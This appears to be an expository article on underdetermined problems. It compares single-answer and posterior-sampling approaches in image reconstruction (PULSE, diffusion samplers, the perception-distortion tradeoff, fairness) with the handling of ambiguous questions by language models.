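# Returning one plausible answer or conveying the range of answers to an underdetermined question

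## When the available information fits more than one answer

A question is underdetermined when the available information fits more than one answer. Such questions are common in image reconstruction, where a computer estimates a picture from incomplete data, and in question answering, where a language model replies to a query that leaves something out. In both fields, a system can return one plausible answer or convey that other answers also fit.

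Super-resolution is the task of estimating a high-resolution image from a low-resolution one. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) did this for small, blurred photographs of faces by searching for sharp, realistic faces that shrink back to the blurred one. Starting the search from different random points produced visibly different faces, all of which reduced to the same low-resolution picture. In the most extreme setting, the input was 16 by 16 pixels and the output was 1,024 by 1,024.

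The second case, from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), is the question "Who played Annie?" Screen versions came out in 1982, 1999 and 2014, each with a different actress. The question therefore has at least three interpretations, which are specific readings of an ambiguous question, each with its own answer. A reply that names one actress may be accurate about one film but useless to a person who meant another.

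### Measurements, priors and posteriors

Researchers describe the image case with a small set of terms. The measurement, y, is the data a reconstruction starts from, such as a low-resolution photograph or an incomplete MRI scan. The forward model, A, is the rule that says which measurement a given true image x would produce. Together they give

y = A(x) + noise.

For a camera, the textbook chapter *Super-resolution and image priors* splits A into two steps: the lens blurs the scene, and the sensor then samples it on a coarse grid. The electronics add the noise. A distant licence plate comes out as a few grey squares, and a 3 and an 8 can produce the same squares. In MRI, the scanner records spatial frequencies instead of pixels, and operators often skip some of them to shorten the scan. *Sampling possible reconstructions of undersampled acquisitions in MR imaging* (Tezcan, Karani and colleagues,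 2022) points out that infinitely many images then match the recorded frequencies.

A 16 by 16 picture supplies 256 brightness values, but a 1,024 by 1,024 picture needs 1,048,576. In *Tomography for Plasma Imaging*, Hamm, Theiler and colleagues (2025) state that for a linear forward model A with more unknowns than independent measurements, infinitely many images reproduce noiseless data exactly. This is because some patterns v have no effect on the measurement, so A(v) = 0. Adding such a pattern to an image x changes the image but not the measurement, since A(x + v) = A(x) + A(v) = A(x). The set of these patterns is called the null space of A.

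A reconstruction is consistent if passing it through the forward model would produce the observed measurement. In *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures*, Morotti, Evangelista and Loli Piccolomini (2026) write each consistent reconstruction as the sum of a part that the measurement fixes and a part from the null space, about which the measurement carries no information. Greater numerical precision doesn't help recover the null-space part. Noise adds candidates, because images that only nearly match the data also become possible.

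Choosing among consistent reconstructions therefore takes information from somewhere else. The prior, p(x), gives the probabilities of possible images before anyone looks at the measurement, and current systems usually learn it from training data. Bayes' rule combines it with the measurement:

p(x given y) ∝ p(y given x) p(x).

The term p(y given x), the likelihood, is the probability of getting the measurement y if x were the true image. The left-hand side is the posterior, which gives the probabilities of the possible images given the measurement. A posterior sample is one image drawn at random according to these probabilities. Drawing many samples shows which images remain possible and how probable each kind is.

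### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has only two fine pixels, each with a brightness where 0 is black and 1 is white. One coarse pixel records their average, without noise, as 0.5.

Every pair that sums to 1 is consistent with this reading, including (1,0), (0,1), (0.5,0.5), (0.8,0.2) and infinitely many others. Adding a multiple of (1,−1) to a pair does not change the reading, because it brightens one pixel and darkens the other by the same amount, which keeps the average the same. In the decomposition that Morotti and her co-authors use, the measurement determines (0.5,0.5), and every other candidate is (0.5,0.5) plus a multiple of (1,−1).

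Now suppose the prior allows only two images, (1,0) with probability 0.7 and (0,1) with probability 0.3. Both would produce a reading of exactly 0.5, so the likelihood is the same for each and the posterior equals the prior. A program that draws posterior samples will return (1,0) about 70% of the time and (0,1) the rest of the time. If a program must return a single image, it needs a rule for choosing one, and different rules lead to different errors.

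The preference for (1,0) comes entirely from the prior, since the reading would have been the same either way. Uniform grey, (0.5,0.5), also fits the measurement exactly, but its posterior probability is zero because the prior excludes it. Samples from the posterior will therefore never include grey, even if the scene really was grey.

Fourier phase retrieval is a larger version of this problem. The instrument records how strong each spatial frequency in an image is but not how the frequencies line up. A face and the same face turned upside down give identical measurements, and only a prior built on upright faces separates them. According to *Beyond Best-of-k* (2026), existing methods commonly fail on such problems by returning well-separated candidates about equally often, whatever their real probabilities. In the two-pixel example, such a method would report an even split where the posterior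 is 70 to 30.

A learned prior also reflects the make-up of its training set. Menon and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 72.6% of the pictures from StyleGAN, the face generator behind their program, showed white people. When they ran the program on photographs from a more balanced dataset, it found a generated face that shrank correctly 79.2% to 90.2% of the time, depending on the racial group. Some of the failures may come from the search rather than the generator, but the true face can lie outside what a learned prior covers, as grey does above.

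### Three reasons for several candidate answers

The blurred face and the Annie question each have several candidate answers, but for different reasons, and a third reason applies to neither. The distinction matters because each reason calls for a different remedy.

In the image case, the data lack the information. A larger training set can improve the prior, but it can't restore what the instrument never recorded. Tezcan and colleagues make this point about MRI. The direct remedy is to measure more. Some phones do this by taking a rapid burst of photographs. The hand shakes slightly, so each frame samples the scene at a slightly different offset, and software merges the frames into a finer grid. According to *Super-resolution and image priors*, the extra detail obtained this way is real in the sense that the camera measured it.

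Shifting the same sensor doesn't always narrow the possibilities to one answer, however. Suppose a sensor whose pixels are two fine pixels wide moves along a row in steps of one fine pixel. It reads 0.5 at every position for both 1,0,1,0 and 0,1,0,1. Fu, Litterio and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Super Resolution without Image Priors*, remove this ambiguity by adding measurements with a different pixel size. In a single row, the total brightness of three neighbouring fine pixels minus the total of the last two gives the first pixel. For (1,0,0), the totals are 1 and 0, so the first pixel is 1. For (0,1,0), the totals are 1 and 1, so the first pixel is 0.

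Two-dimensional images need at least three pixel sizes, no two of which share a common factor. Fu and colleagues tested this with effective pixels of 221, 234 and 247 micrometres, which are 17, 18 and 19 times 13 micrometres. They recovered fine structure comparable to that of a 13-micrometre sensor without any image prior. Their scheme needs k² shifted exposures for a pixel k times too wide, so the 17-fold size alone takes 289. It can't be used for an old photograph of a scene that no longer exists.

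The question "Who played Annie?" has three answers, all on record, and the right one depends on what the user meant. The natural remedy is to ask the user, since looking up more facts about the films would only strengthen the evidence for each answer.

The remaining reason is that the system lacks a settled fact. For example, "Who played Annie in the 1999 version?" is a clear question with one answer, even if the system can't determine which of two names is correct. The system needs a search tool or better training, and without either it should abstain.

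Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, put the last two sources of doubt into one formula. For a question q, an answer a and interpretations d,

P(a given q) = Σ P(a given d) P(d given q),

where the sum runs over the interpretations. The factor P(d given q) is doubt about what the user meant, and P(a given d) is doubt about the fact. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a user means the 1982 film with probability 0.6 and that the system puts 0.9 on the right actress for that film. If her name fits no other version, its overall probability is 0.54. A system facing a perfectly clear question about an obscure film might also put 0.54 on its best guess. The two numbers are identical, but the first system should ask the user and the second should look the answer up. A single confidence score hides the difference.

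Researchers disagree about how to classify ambiguity. The usual scheme divides uncertainty into aleatoric, which is inherent in the task, and epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, count ambiguity as aleatoric. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) objects that this uncertainty is reducible, because a user can clear up an ambiguous question in one reply. *Position* (2025) goes further and argues that the two-way scheme can't handle missing input or doubt about which task the user wants done. Classifying uncertainty by its remedy avoids most of this dispute. Nahum and colleagues and *Why Don't You Know?* agree that ambiguity calls for clarification and ignorance calls for more knowledge.

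Some questions, such as "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert", have many right answers, but any one is enough. *Why Don't You Know?* separates this case from ambiguity and ignorance with 539 matched sets of questions. Each set has a version with one answer, a version that accepts any of several, and a version without the context needed to answer it. An example of the second version, about the English Civil War, is "Name one of the two main factions", where either faction is a complete answer.

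### Kinds of ambiguity in questions

Su and Cardie sort ambiguous questions into six main types, by what the wording leaves open.

| Type | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The year or period | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several people or things with the same name | "Who is Ben Stone?", a name that several unrelated characters share |
| Version | Which form of one work or product | "Who played Annie?" |
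| Scope | The level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could mean a continent, a front or a single battle |
| Meaning | The sense of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", a request for a translation or for a cultural symbol |
| Place | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", with different dates in the US and the UK |

Identity and version are easy to confuse. The characters called Ben Stone share only a name, while the Annie films are versions of the same work. A question can also belong to more than one type, which Su and Cardie allow. For example, "Who was the president?" leaves out both the country and the year.

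Most of the evidence on how common questions with more than one plausible answer are comes from AmbigQA, a dataset that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2020. They took 14,042 questions from a collection of real search queries. Annotators looked for every plausible answer to each question and wrote a version of the question to fit each answer. Over half of the questions were ambiguous. Su and Cardie drew a random sample of 1,000 questions from the dataset, of which 575 were labeled ambiguous. Those 575 had 2,460 rewritten versions in total, or about 4.3 interpretations each.

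Search queries may be especially prone to ambiguity. Cole and colleagues note that people who type them have no answer in mind, so the ambiguity is often accidental. They also suggest that all queries may be somewhat ambiguous, in which case the "over half" figure partly reflects how hard the annotators looked for other interpretations. Counting interpretations also gives unlikely ones the same weight as likely ones. Nahum and colleagues give the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which could concern Canadian or Australian money but usually concerns American. The figure is good evidence that ambiguity is common in search queries, but weaker evidence that the most likely reading would serve half of all users badly.

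### One true image, several true answers

The parallel between images and questions is limited because a photograph has one true original, even when nobody can recover it. Menon and colleagues observe that the set of realistic images that shrink to the given picture must contain that original. The other images in the set are false, however convincing they look. In the two-pixel example, a report that lists both (1,0) and (0,1) includes at least one scene that never existed.

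An ambiguous question may have several correct answers. All three actresses played Annie, so a reply that names each of them with her film contains no error. Different interpretations can also share an answer. Nahum and colleagues mention the question "What is the tallest building in the world?", where the tallest building may be the same whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor.

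Often the user had one film in mind, so the system has a single intended answer to find, much as there is a single original image. But a user who doesn't know that several versions exist may not have meant any particular one. The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 in the two-pixel example concern a fact about the scene, whereas a probability for each film may not correspond to any settled intention of this user. If the system asked which film they meant, they would be choosing for the first time.

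## What one reconstructed image shows and what it hides

The two-pixel example, with a posterior of 0.7 for (1,0) and 0.3 for (0,1), shows how three common rules for returning a single image differ. One way to compare them is squared error, the sum of the squared brightness differences between the returned image and the true one.

### Three rules for choosing an image

The posterior mean is the average of all possible images, weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.7 × (1,0) + 0.3 × (0,1) = (0.7,0.3), a light grey pixel beside a dark grey one. If the true image is (1,0), both pixels are wrong by 0.3 and the squared error is 0.18. If the true image is (0,1), both are wrong by 0.7 and the squared error is 0.98. The expected squared error is therefore 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42.

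The mean has the lowest expected error, 0.42. Any other image has an expected error of 0.42 plus its squared distance from the mean.

The most probable image, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is (1,0), and its squared distance from the mean is 0.18. It is exactly right 70% of the time and has a squared error of 2 the rest of the time, so its expected squared error is 0.60.

A posterior sample can be either image. It comes from the same distribution as the true image, so its average squared distance from the mean is also 0.42. Its expected squared error is therefore 0.84, twice that of the mean.

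| Rule | Image returned | Expected squared error | Chance of returning the true image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Always (0.7,0.3) | 0.42 | 0% |
| Most probable image | Always (1,0) | 0.60 | 70% |
| Posterior sample | (1,0) 70% of the time, (0,1) 30% of the time | 0.84 | 58% |

The rule with the lowest squared error never returns the true image. It returns the mean, (0.7, 0.3), which fits the measurement because the two values average to 0.5, but the prior excludes it. Menon and colleagues trace the blur in many super-resolution systems to this averaging, because engineers commonly train them to minimise squared error. Blur is a weak sign of doubt, because someone looking at (0.7, 0.3) can't tell whether the program averaged two sharp candidates or found a scene that really was grey.

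The other two rules return sharp images that don't show the uncertainty. The rule that picks the most probable image also never returns the less likely candidate, however often that candidate is the true one.

In larger problems, the most probable image can be quite unrepresentative. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) built a test picture from 100 small tiles, drawn at random from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks. They added noise to the picture and then reconstructed it. Each digit image had a prior probability of 1 in 59,400, but the blank image had a probability of 1 in 11 because all the blanks are identical. As the noise increased, the most probable reconstruction contained more and more blanks, even though about ten in eleven of the original tiles were digits. The posterior mean gave blurred digits instead.

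### The tradeoff between accuracy and realism

Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict is general. They plot each reconstruction method on two axes. The first, distortion, is the average difference between a reconstruction and its own original, measured by squared error or any other similarity score. The second, perceptual quality, is the distance between the distribution of the method's outputs and the distribution of real images. It does not depend on whether an output resembles its own original.

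The second axis corresponds to a real-or-fake test. An observer sees either a real image or a reconstruction, with equal chances, and has to say which it is. The best possible success rate is

½ + ½ × (total variation distance between the two distributions),

where the total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the two-pixel example, the observer always catches the posterior mean, because no real image is grey. Posterior samples reduce the observer to guessing, at 50%. The most probable image falls in between, at 65%. Each (1,0) looks entirely real, but the method never returns (0,1), so an observer who sees (0,1) knows that it is real. Realism in this sense therefore requires the right variety of outputs as well as a convincing look.

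The tradeoff is the curve

P(D) = the smallest distance from real images that any method can reach with average distortion of at most D.

The curve can't rise as D grows, because a looser limit on distortion still allows every method that met the stricter one. For most distance measures, the curve is also convex, because choosing at random between two methods does at least as well as the average of the two. Convexity makes the tradeoff most severe at the ends, where, for example, a method that is already very accurate gives up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy.

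Methods at the accurate end of the curve usually produce images that aren't fully realistic, because they choose the image with the lowest expected distortion for each measurement separately. This doesn't ensure that the outputs, taken together, vary as real images do. Blau and Michaeli show that minimising a given distortion measure may produce that match for one distribution of images, but that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can break it. A better distortion measure can reduce the tradeoff between accuracy and realism but can't remove it.

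For squared error, they also limit the price of realism. Given the measurement, the truth and a posterior sample are two independent draws from the same distribution. Each lies at the same expected squared distance from the mean, and independence makes the cross term zero, so

expected error of a sample = D\* + D\* = 2D\*,

where D\* is the error of the posterior mean. Over many measurements, posterior samples have the same distribution as real images, so they are perfectly realistic. Perfect realism therefore never has to cost more than twice the minimum squared error, which is 3 decibels on the scale engineers use.

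Blau and Michaeli then compared 16 super-resolution algorithms on fourfold enlargement. No algorithm had both the lowest distortion and the best realism on any of six distortion measures. The most realistic methods had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or about twice the squared error. This result could also mean that nobody had yet built an algorithm that achieves both, so the proof is stronger evidence.

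### When a posterior sample is not the best realistic image

The factor of two is an upper limit, and a method can often do better. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for squared error. They measure realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square change that would turn one distribution of images into another. The lowest error at distance P from real images is

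D(P) = D\* + (P\* − P)², for P up to P\*,

where P\* is the distance of the posterior mean's outputs from real images. Perfect realism costs D\* + P\*², and P\*² is never larger than D\*.

A method can have a lower expected error than posterior sampling and still be perfectly realistic, as a made-up sensor shows. Suppose a single pixel has brightness 0, 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely, and the sensor reports only whether the number is even or odd. After an even reading, the brightness could be 0 or 2, with a mean of 1. After an odd reading, it could be 1 or 3, with a mean of 2. Returning the mean gives an expected squared error of 1, while returning a posterior sample gives 2. Another method returns 0 or 1 at random after an even reading, and 2 or 3 after an odd one. It is perfectly realistic because it returns all four values equally often over many readings, and its expected squared error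 is 1.5.

In the two-pixel example, by contrast, no realistic method beats a posterior sample. The measurement fixes the total brightness exactly and gives no information about the difference between the pixels. Freirich and colleagues identify this all-or-nothing pattern as the case where posterior sampling is optimal, but think it is unlikely in most practical problems.

They also prove that weighted averages of the posterior mean and the best perfectly realistic image reach every point on the curve between the two. When they mixed the outputs of an accurate network and a realistic one, one mixture had nearly the same error as SRGAN, an existing method (18.15 against 18.09), but came closer to real images on their statistical measure. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) and *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) both start from the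 same exact curve and look for ways to move along it. Moving along the curve lets a user choose between a smoother image and a sharper one, but the user still sees only one image.

### Only posterior sampling is both consistent and realistic

After an even reading, the less demanding method for the even-or-odd sensor sometimes returns 1, which is odd and so can't be the truth. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2023) consider deterministic degradations, where each true image x produces exactly one measurement y, without noise. In *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Theorem 3.1), they prove that a method for reversing such a degradation is perfectly consistent and perfectly realistic if and only if it is a posterior sampler. Any other method must therefore fall short on consistency or realism.

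The proof is short when the images form a discrete set. Take a method with both properties and an image x that produces y. Because the method is consistent, it returns x only when the measurement is y. Because it is realistic, it returns x overall with probability p(x). Therefore

P(method returns x given y) = p(x) / p(y).

Bayes' rule gives the posterior as p(y given x) p(x) / p(y). Since x always produces y, p(y given x) is 1, so the posterior is also p(x) / p(y).

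Conversely, a posterior sampler always returns an image that fits the measurement, because images that don't fit have zero posterior probability. Across all measurements, its outputs follow the prior distribution, so they are also realistic.

So a system that always returns the same image for the same measurement can't have both properties unless the measurement leaves only one candidate. In the two-pixel example, it would have to return either (1,0) every time or (0,1) every time, but realism requires a 70 to 30 split between them.

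Fixed systems can still come close to realism, but Ohayon and colleagues argue that they do so by becoming erratic. In their example, each scene is a point, the points are spread evenly over a disc, and the measurement gives only the horizontal position. A fixed system assigns one height to each horizontal position, so its outputs form a curve. To cover the disc, the curve has to zigzag steeply, so a tiny change in the measurement moves the output a long way.

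A test of this idea used four networks to reconstruct photographs of faces with the upper three-quarters blanked out. Two networks always gave the same output for the same photograph, and the other two also took random numbers as input. One network of each kind was trained with a penalty for reacting strongly to barely visible changes in the photograph. The penalty worsened the realism score, where lower is better, from 14.4 to 39.1 without random input, but only from 14.1 to 19.3 with it.

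However, the random network without the penalty hardly varied its output. Its pixels changed by an average of 0.007 between runs on the same photograph, compared with 0.105 with the penalty. Feeding random numbers to a system therefore doesn't guarantee that repeated runs will reveal the alternatives.

### Realism and uncertainty

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) try to explain hallucinations, details that look real but are absent from the true image, by relating realism to uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the error. Entropy describes how widely a random quantity spreads, and entropy power is the variance of Gaussian noise with the same entropy. A problem's inherent uncertainty is the entropy power of the true image given the measurement, and no method's error can have a lower entropy power.

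Cohen and colleagues prove that the lowest attainable uncertainty rises with realism, and that perfect realism requires at least twice the inherent uncertainty. The reason is similar to the one for squared error. They compare a method's outputs with the posterior separately for each measurement, so only a posterior sampler counts as perfectly realistic. Its error is the difference between two independent draws from the posterior, which varies more than either draw does. If the posterior is Gaussian with variance 1 in each pixel, the error of the mean has variance 1 and the error of a sample has variance 2. For other distributions, the entropy power of a sample's error is at least twice that of the posterior.

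Blau and Michaeli's factor of two is an upper limit on how much realism must increase squared error, and a clever method can stay below it, as the even-or-odd sensor shows. The factor of two in Cohen and colleagues' theorem is a lower limit on uncertainty. The clever method is not a counterexample to that theorem because it doesn't meet their stricter definition of realism.

Cohen and colleagues tested 16 methods on fourfold super-resolution and 11 settings of a diffusion model on filling in missing parts of images. No method combined the best realism with the lowest uncertainty. These experiments test the theorem only indirectly. The researchers measured uncertainty with an upper bound on entropy, calculated from the spread of the errors, because entropy itself is very hard to estimate for whole images. They measured realism with three automatic scores for how good an image looks, rather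 than the distance in the theorem. In the missing-parts test, the 11 settings differed in uncertainty by only about 3%. The experiments also didn't count false details, so the link to hallucination rests on the theory and on selected example images.

### How PULSE finds a face

PULSE, the face program from the introduction, returns sharp images but follows none of the three rules. Its face generator, StyleGAN, turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic face. PULSE searches for a vector whose face matches the blurred photograph:

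1. It picks a random latent vector on the surface of a sphere. Random vectors with hundreds of entries nearly all lie close to such a surface, so the vectors there tend to give realistic faces.
2. StyleGAN turns the vector into a sharp face.
3. PULSE shrinks that face to the size of the blurred photograph and measures the difference between the two, which Menon and colleagues call the downscaling loss.
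4. It calculates which small change to the vector would reduce the difference, makes that change and moves the vector back onto the sphere.
5. After 100 rounds, which take about five seconds, it accepts the face if the remaining difference is below a set limit.

The first public version of the code left out the last check and could return a face that didn't match. Menon and colleagues found that a single vector was too restrictive to match most photographs, so they gave each of StyleGAN's 18 layers its own vector and added a penalty to keep the vectors similar.

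PULSE never calculates how probable a face is compared with the others that fit. The result depends on where the search starts and stops, so the frequency of each kind of face over repeated runs needn't match its posterior probability.

Menon and colleagues' own tests show the tradeoff between accuracy and realism. Forty people rated faces from 1 to 5, and PULSE averaged 3.60, close to the 3.74 for the original photographs and well above the 2.92 for the best competitor. But PULSE was less accurate pixel by pixel, scoring 22.0 decibels against 25.9 for FSRNet, a network that tends towards the average face, and 23.4 for ordinary smooth enlargement.

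PULSE's squared error is about 2.5 times FSRNet's. An ideal posterior sampler would have at most twice FSRNet's squared error, so PULSE seems to be less accurate than realism required. Part of the gap may come from the training data, since FSRNet was trained on the same celebrity collection that supplied the test photographs, while PULSE's generator, StyleGAN, was trained on a different one.

The developers warned against treating the output as a likeness. Duke University's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020) says the program could not turn a blurred security camera image into a clear picture of a real person. A document published with the program said that it was intended "purely as an art project" and that a blurred photograph can't identify anyone.

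### The Obama image

In June 2020, soon after an easy-to-run version of the code appeared online, someone gave PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned a sharp picture of a white man. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), PULSE also produced white-looking faces from pixelated photographs of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

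*Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) found that PULSE changed the apparent race of 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white faces.

The developers said the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data, though other factors might have contributed. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, also wrote that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased. Deborah Raji, an AI accountability researcher, objected to reducing the problem to data and called it negligent that nobody had tested for this situation.

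The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search instead. Using the same StyleGAN model and pixelated photograph, he ran a different search that started from various random points, and it produced more faces that did not look white. Klingemann told The Verge that millions of faces probably reduce to the same pixels and that all are "equally 'correct'". They all fit the pixelated photograph equally well, though they may not be equally probable.

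Menon and colleagues had tested whether the search was at fault by running PULSE from many more starting points and on spheres of different sizes, but neither change seemed to make a difference. They concluded that the likely source was StyleGAN itself, because most of the faces it generates are white. Klingemann's result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, but he used his own search method, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

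*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) shows why the choice of method matters. Suppose 80% of pictures show dogs and 20% show cats, and a cat picture is at most twice as likely as a dog picture to produce any given blurred image. The posterior probability of a dog is then always at least 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two-thirds. A program that always returns the more probable animal will therefore never return a cat, even though cats make up 20% of the pictures.

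They then ran PULSE with a generator trained on this mix of animals. It turned 80% of cats into dogs but only 2% of dogs into cats. At those rates, a set of pictures that was 20% cats would come out about 6% cats. When cats made up 80% of the training pictures, the pattern reversed, and PULSE turned 98% of dogs into cats. The direction of the error therefore depends on the training data, but its size also depends on the method, since posterior sampling made roughly as many errors on cats as on dogs.

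Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, found a similar interaction with human faces. They compared PULSE and four other methods, using one training set balanced by race and another that copied the racial mix of common face datasets. The unbalanced set made most methods less fair. One diffusion method went from the fairest of the five to the least fair, while a posterior sampling method hardly changed. No method passed their statistical test of fairness, even with balanced data.

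## Sampling many reconstructions of the same measurement

One posterior sample has a larger squared error than the posterior mean, but a set of samples can show alternatives that a single image cannot. The set is misleading if those alternatives appear with the wrong frequencies.

### How a diffusion model draws samples

Many current samplers use a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. To train one, engineers add random noise of strength σ to clean images and teach a network to recover the originals with the lowest squared error. The ideal network therefore returns the posterior mean, the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is.

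This average also gives the score, which is the direction in which a small change to a noisy picture raises its log probability fastest. For a noisy picture x_t,

score = (average clean image − x_t) / σ².

In the two-pixel example, suppose the noisy picture is (0.9,0.4). If σ is 1, both clean images are plausible, so the ideal network returns a blend of them, about (0.79,0.21). If σ is 0.2, the picture almost certainly came from (1,0), so the network returns (1,0). The generator therefore starts with a blurred estimate and settles on one image as the noise falls.

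To generate images that fit a measurement y, the program needs the score of the posterior. Daras, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, use Bayes' rule to split it into two terms:

∇ log p(x_t given y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y given x_t).

The first term is the prior score, which comes from the trained network. The second is the likelihood score, which points towards pictures that fit the measurement better. A typical program then works as follows:

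1. It fills the picture with random noise.
2. The network estimates the average clean image, which gives the prior score.
3. The program passes this estimate through the forward model, compares the result with the measurement, and works out which small change to the noisy picture would reduce the difference.
4. It moves the picture according to both terms, adds a little fresh noise, and lowers the overall noise level.
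5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.

Running the program again with new random noise gives another sample. Training does not use the forward model, so the same network can be used for super-resolution, deblurring or MRI.

### The error in the likelihood score

The likelihood score is hard to calculate because the measurement depends on the final clean image, x_0, and many clean images are still possible at a noisy step. The exact likelihood averages over all of them:

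p(y given x_t) = ∫ p(y given x_0) p(x_0 given x_t) dx_0.

Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), a well-known method, replaces this average with the likelihood of a single image, the network's estimate from step 2. This is harmless in the two-pixel example, because both candidates and every blend of them average to 0.5. But in general it doesn't account for how much the possible clean images differ.

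For example, suppose that at some step the possible values of one pixel still have a variance of 0.5, and that the sensor adds noise with a variance of 0.01. The reading should then have a variance of 0.51 around its predicted value. DPS in its basic form assumes 0.01, so its correction towards the measurement is 51 times too strong. In practice, DPS replaces the theoretical strength with a step size that users tune by hand for each problem, and different settings give different reconstructions. Other methods add an estimate of the missing variance, but with noisy data their formulas work only for linear forward models and Gaussian noise.

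Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, examined how these shortcuts affect the samples, using simple priors with several separate clusters for which they could calculate the exact posterior at every noise level. In their linear tests, the measurement left only one cluster possible, but two methods that add the missing variance still returned some points from the others. DPS gave the measurement too much or too little weight at intermediate steps, depending on the step size. Such errors can produce the wrong proportions between clusters, points that don't fit the measurement, or points that fit it but that the prior excludes. Every method used the exact prior score, so a better-trained network would not have removed the errors.

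Some samplers avoid this approximation but need more computation. One by Tezcan and colleagues takes a random walk through the latent vectors of an MRI image generator. It accepts or rejects each step by a rule that makes it visit vectors in proportion to their posterior probability over a long enough walk. Daras and colleagues cite a proof that, for some problems, no algorithm can sample the posterior in polynomial time, even though sampling the prior is fast.

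### Dual Flow

*Dual Flow* (Yesilyurt and Oktem, 2026) trains a network for a known forward model, so it does not need to approximate the likelihood score. The method starts with an image of random noise and the noisy recorded measurement, and updates them together. At each step, the network uses both to estimate the average clean image. The image then moves part of the way towards this estimate, and the measurement moves the same fraction of the way towards what the forward model would produce from the estimate.

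With k steps left, the fraction is 1/k. It reaches 1 at the last step, so the final measurement is exactly what the forward model produces from the final picture. The picture is therefore guaranteed to agree with the program's cleaned-up measurement, but not necessarily with the recorded one. Yesilyurt and Oktem report more accurate and realistic results than competing methods, in less time. However, the method handles only linear forward models, and one network no longer works for every kind of measurement.

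Avoiding the likelihood approximation doesn't guarantee the right frequencies either, as a one-pixel calculation shows. Suppose brightness, measured from its average, follows a Gaussian with variance 1, and the sensor adds Gaussian noise that also has variance 1. After a reading of 1.5, the posterior has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.5. Solving the Dual Flow equations with a perfect network and very small steps gives

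output = (starting noise + 2 × reading) / 3.

The outputs of repeated runs on a reading of 1.5 would thus have a mean of 1 and a variance of only 1/9. The outputs have the right distribution when pooled over all readings, but they vary too little for any one reading. This problem doesn't occur when the sensor has no noise.

### Phase retrieval and the wrong candidate

Frequency errors can be large in practice, as in Fourier phase retrieval, where an image and its upside-down copy give the same measurement. Inverting a colour channel also leaves the measurement unchanged, which adds to the ambiguity. *Beyond Best-of-k* traces many of the wrong results to a sampler that commits to one candidate too early.

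The sampler, DAPS, repeatedly removes the noise from a picture, adjusts the result to fit the measurement, and adds back slightly less noise than before. Removing the noise may produce a realistic face that doesn't fit the measurement. If the nearest image that does fit is an upside-down face, the adjustment moves the picture there. The noise added afterwards is too weak to move it away, so the sampler keeps returning to the upside-down face.

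The proposed correction, PC-DAPS, develops several candidates at once. When they have separated into distinct groups, the program adds noise to each candidate, removes it, and measures how much the candidate changed. Images that are likely under the prior should change little. Without using the true image, the program then replaces candidates from groups that score poorly on this test with copies from better groups.

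| Test images | Method | Correct | Upside down or colour-inverted | Failed | No correct image among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | DAPS | 79.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Faces | PC-DAPS | 97.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| ImageNet, a varied photo collection | DAPS | 38.5% | 42.0% | 19.5% | 25% |
| ImageNet | PC-DAPS | 45.0% | 30.5% | 24.5% | 15% |

The near-even split between correct and transformed images appears on ImageNet. On faces, DAPS found the correct image most of the time without the correction, and the correction removed most of the remaining errors. The correction helped less on ImageNet, where the share of failed reconstructions rose, because a prior over many kinds of scene gives weaker evidence about which way up an image should be.

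A method can also discard unlikely images and still sample the likely ones in the wrong proportions. In a small test with a known posterior, PC-DAPS stopped returning an impossible candidate that DAPS had favoured, but both methods returned the less probable of the two genuine candidates too rarely.

The usual way of scoring these programs had partly hidden the problem. Researchers ran a program several times on each measurement and reported only the result closest to the true image. Users can't make that selection because they don't have the true image.

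### Testing a sampler with one true image per measurement

A sampler is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to outcomes match how often those outcomes are true. If it returns (1,0) in 70% of runs after a reading of 0.5, then about 70% of scenes with that reading should be (1,0). However, real measurements rarely repeat, and a test set usually has only one true image for each. If that image is (1,0), it is compatible with a 70 to 30 split, an even split, or almost any other.

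Researchers therefore pool results from many different measurements. According to *Field-level inference under pressure* (2026), a region that holds 68% of a calibrated posterior should contain the truth in about 68% of test cases, the same rate at which it would contain a new sample from the posterior.

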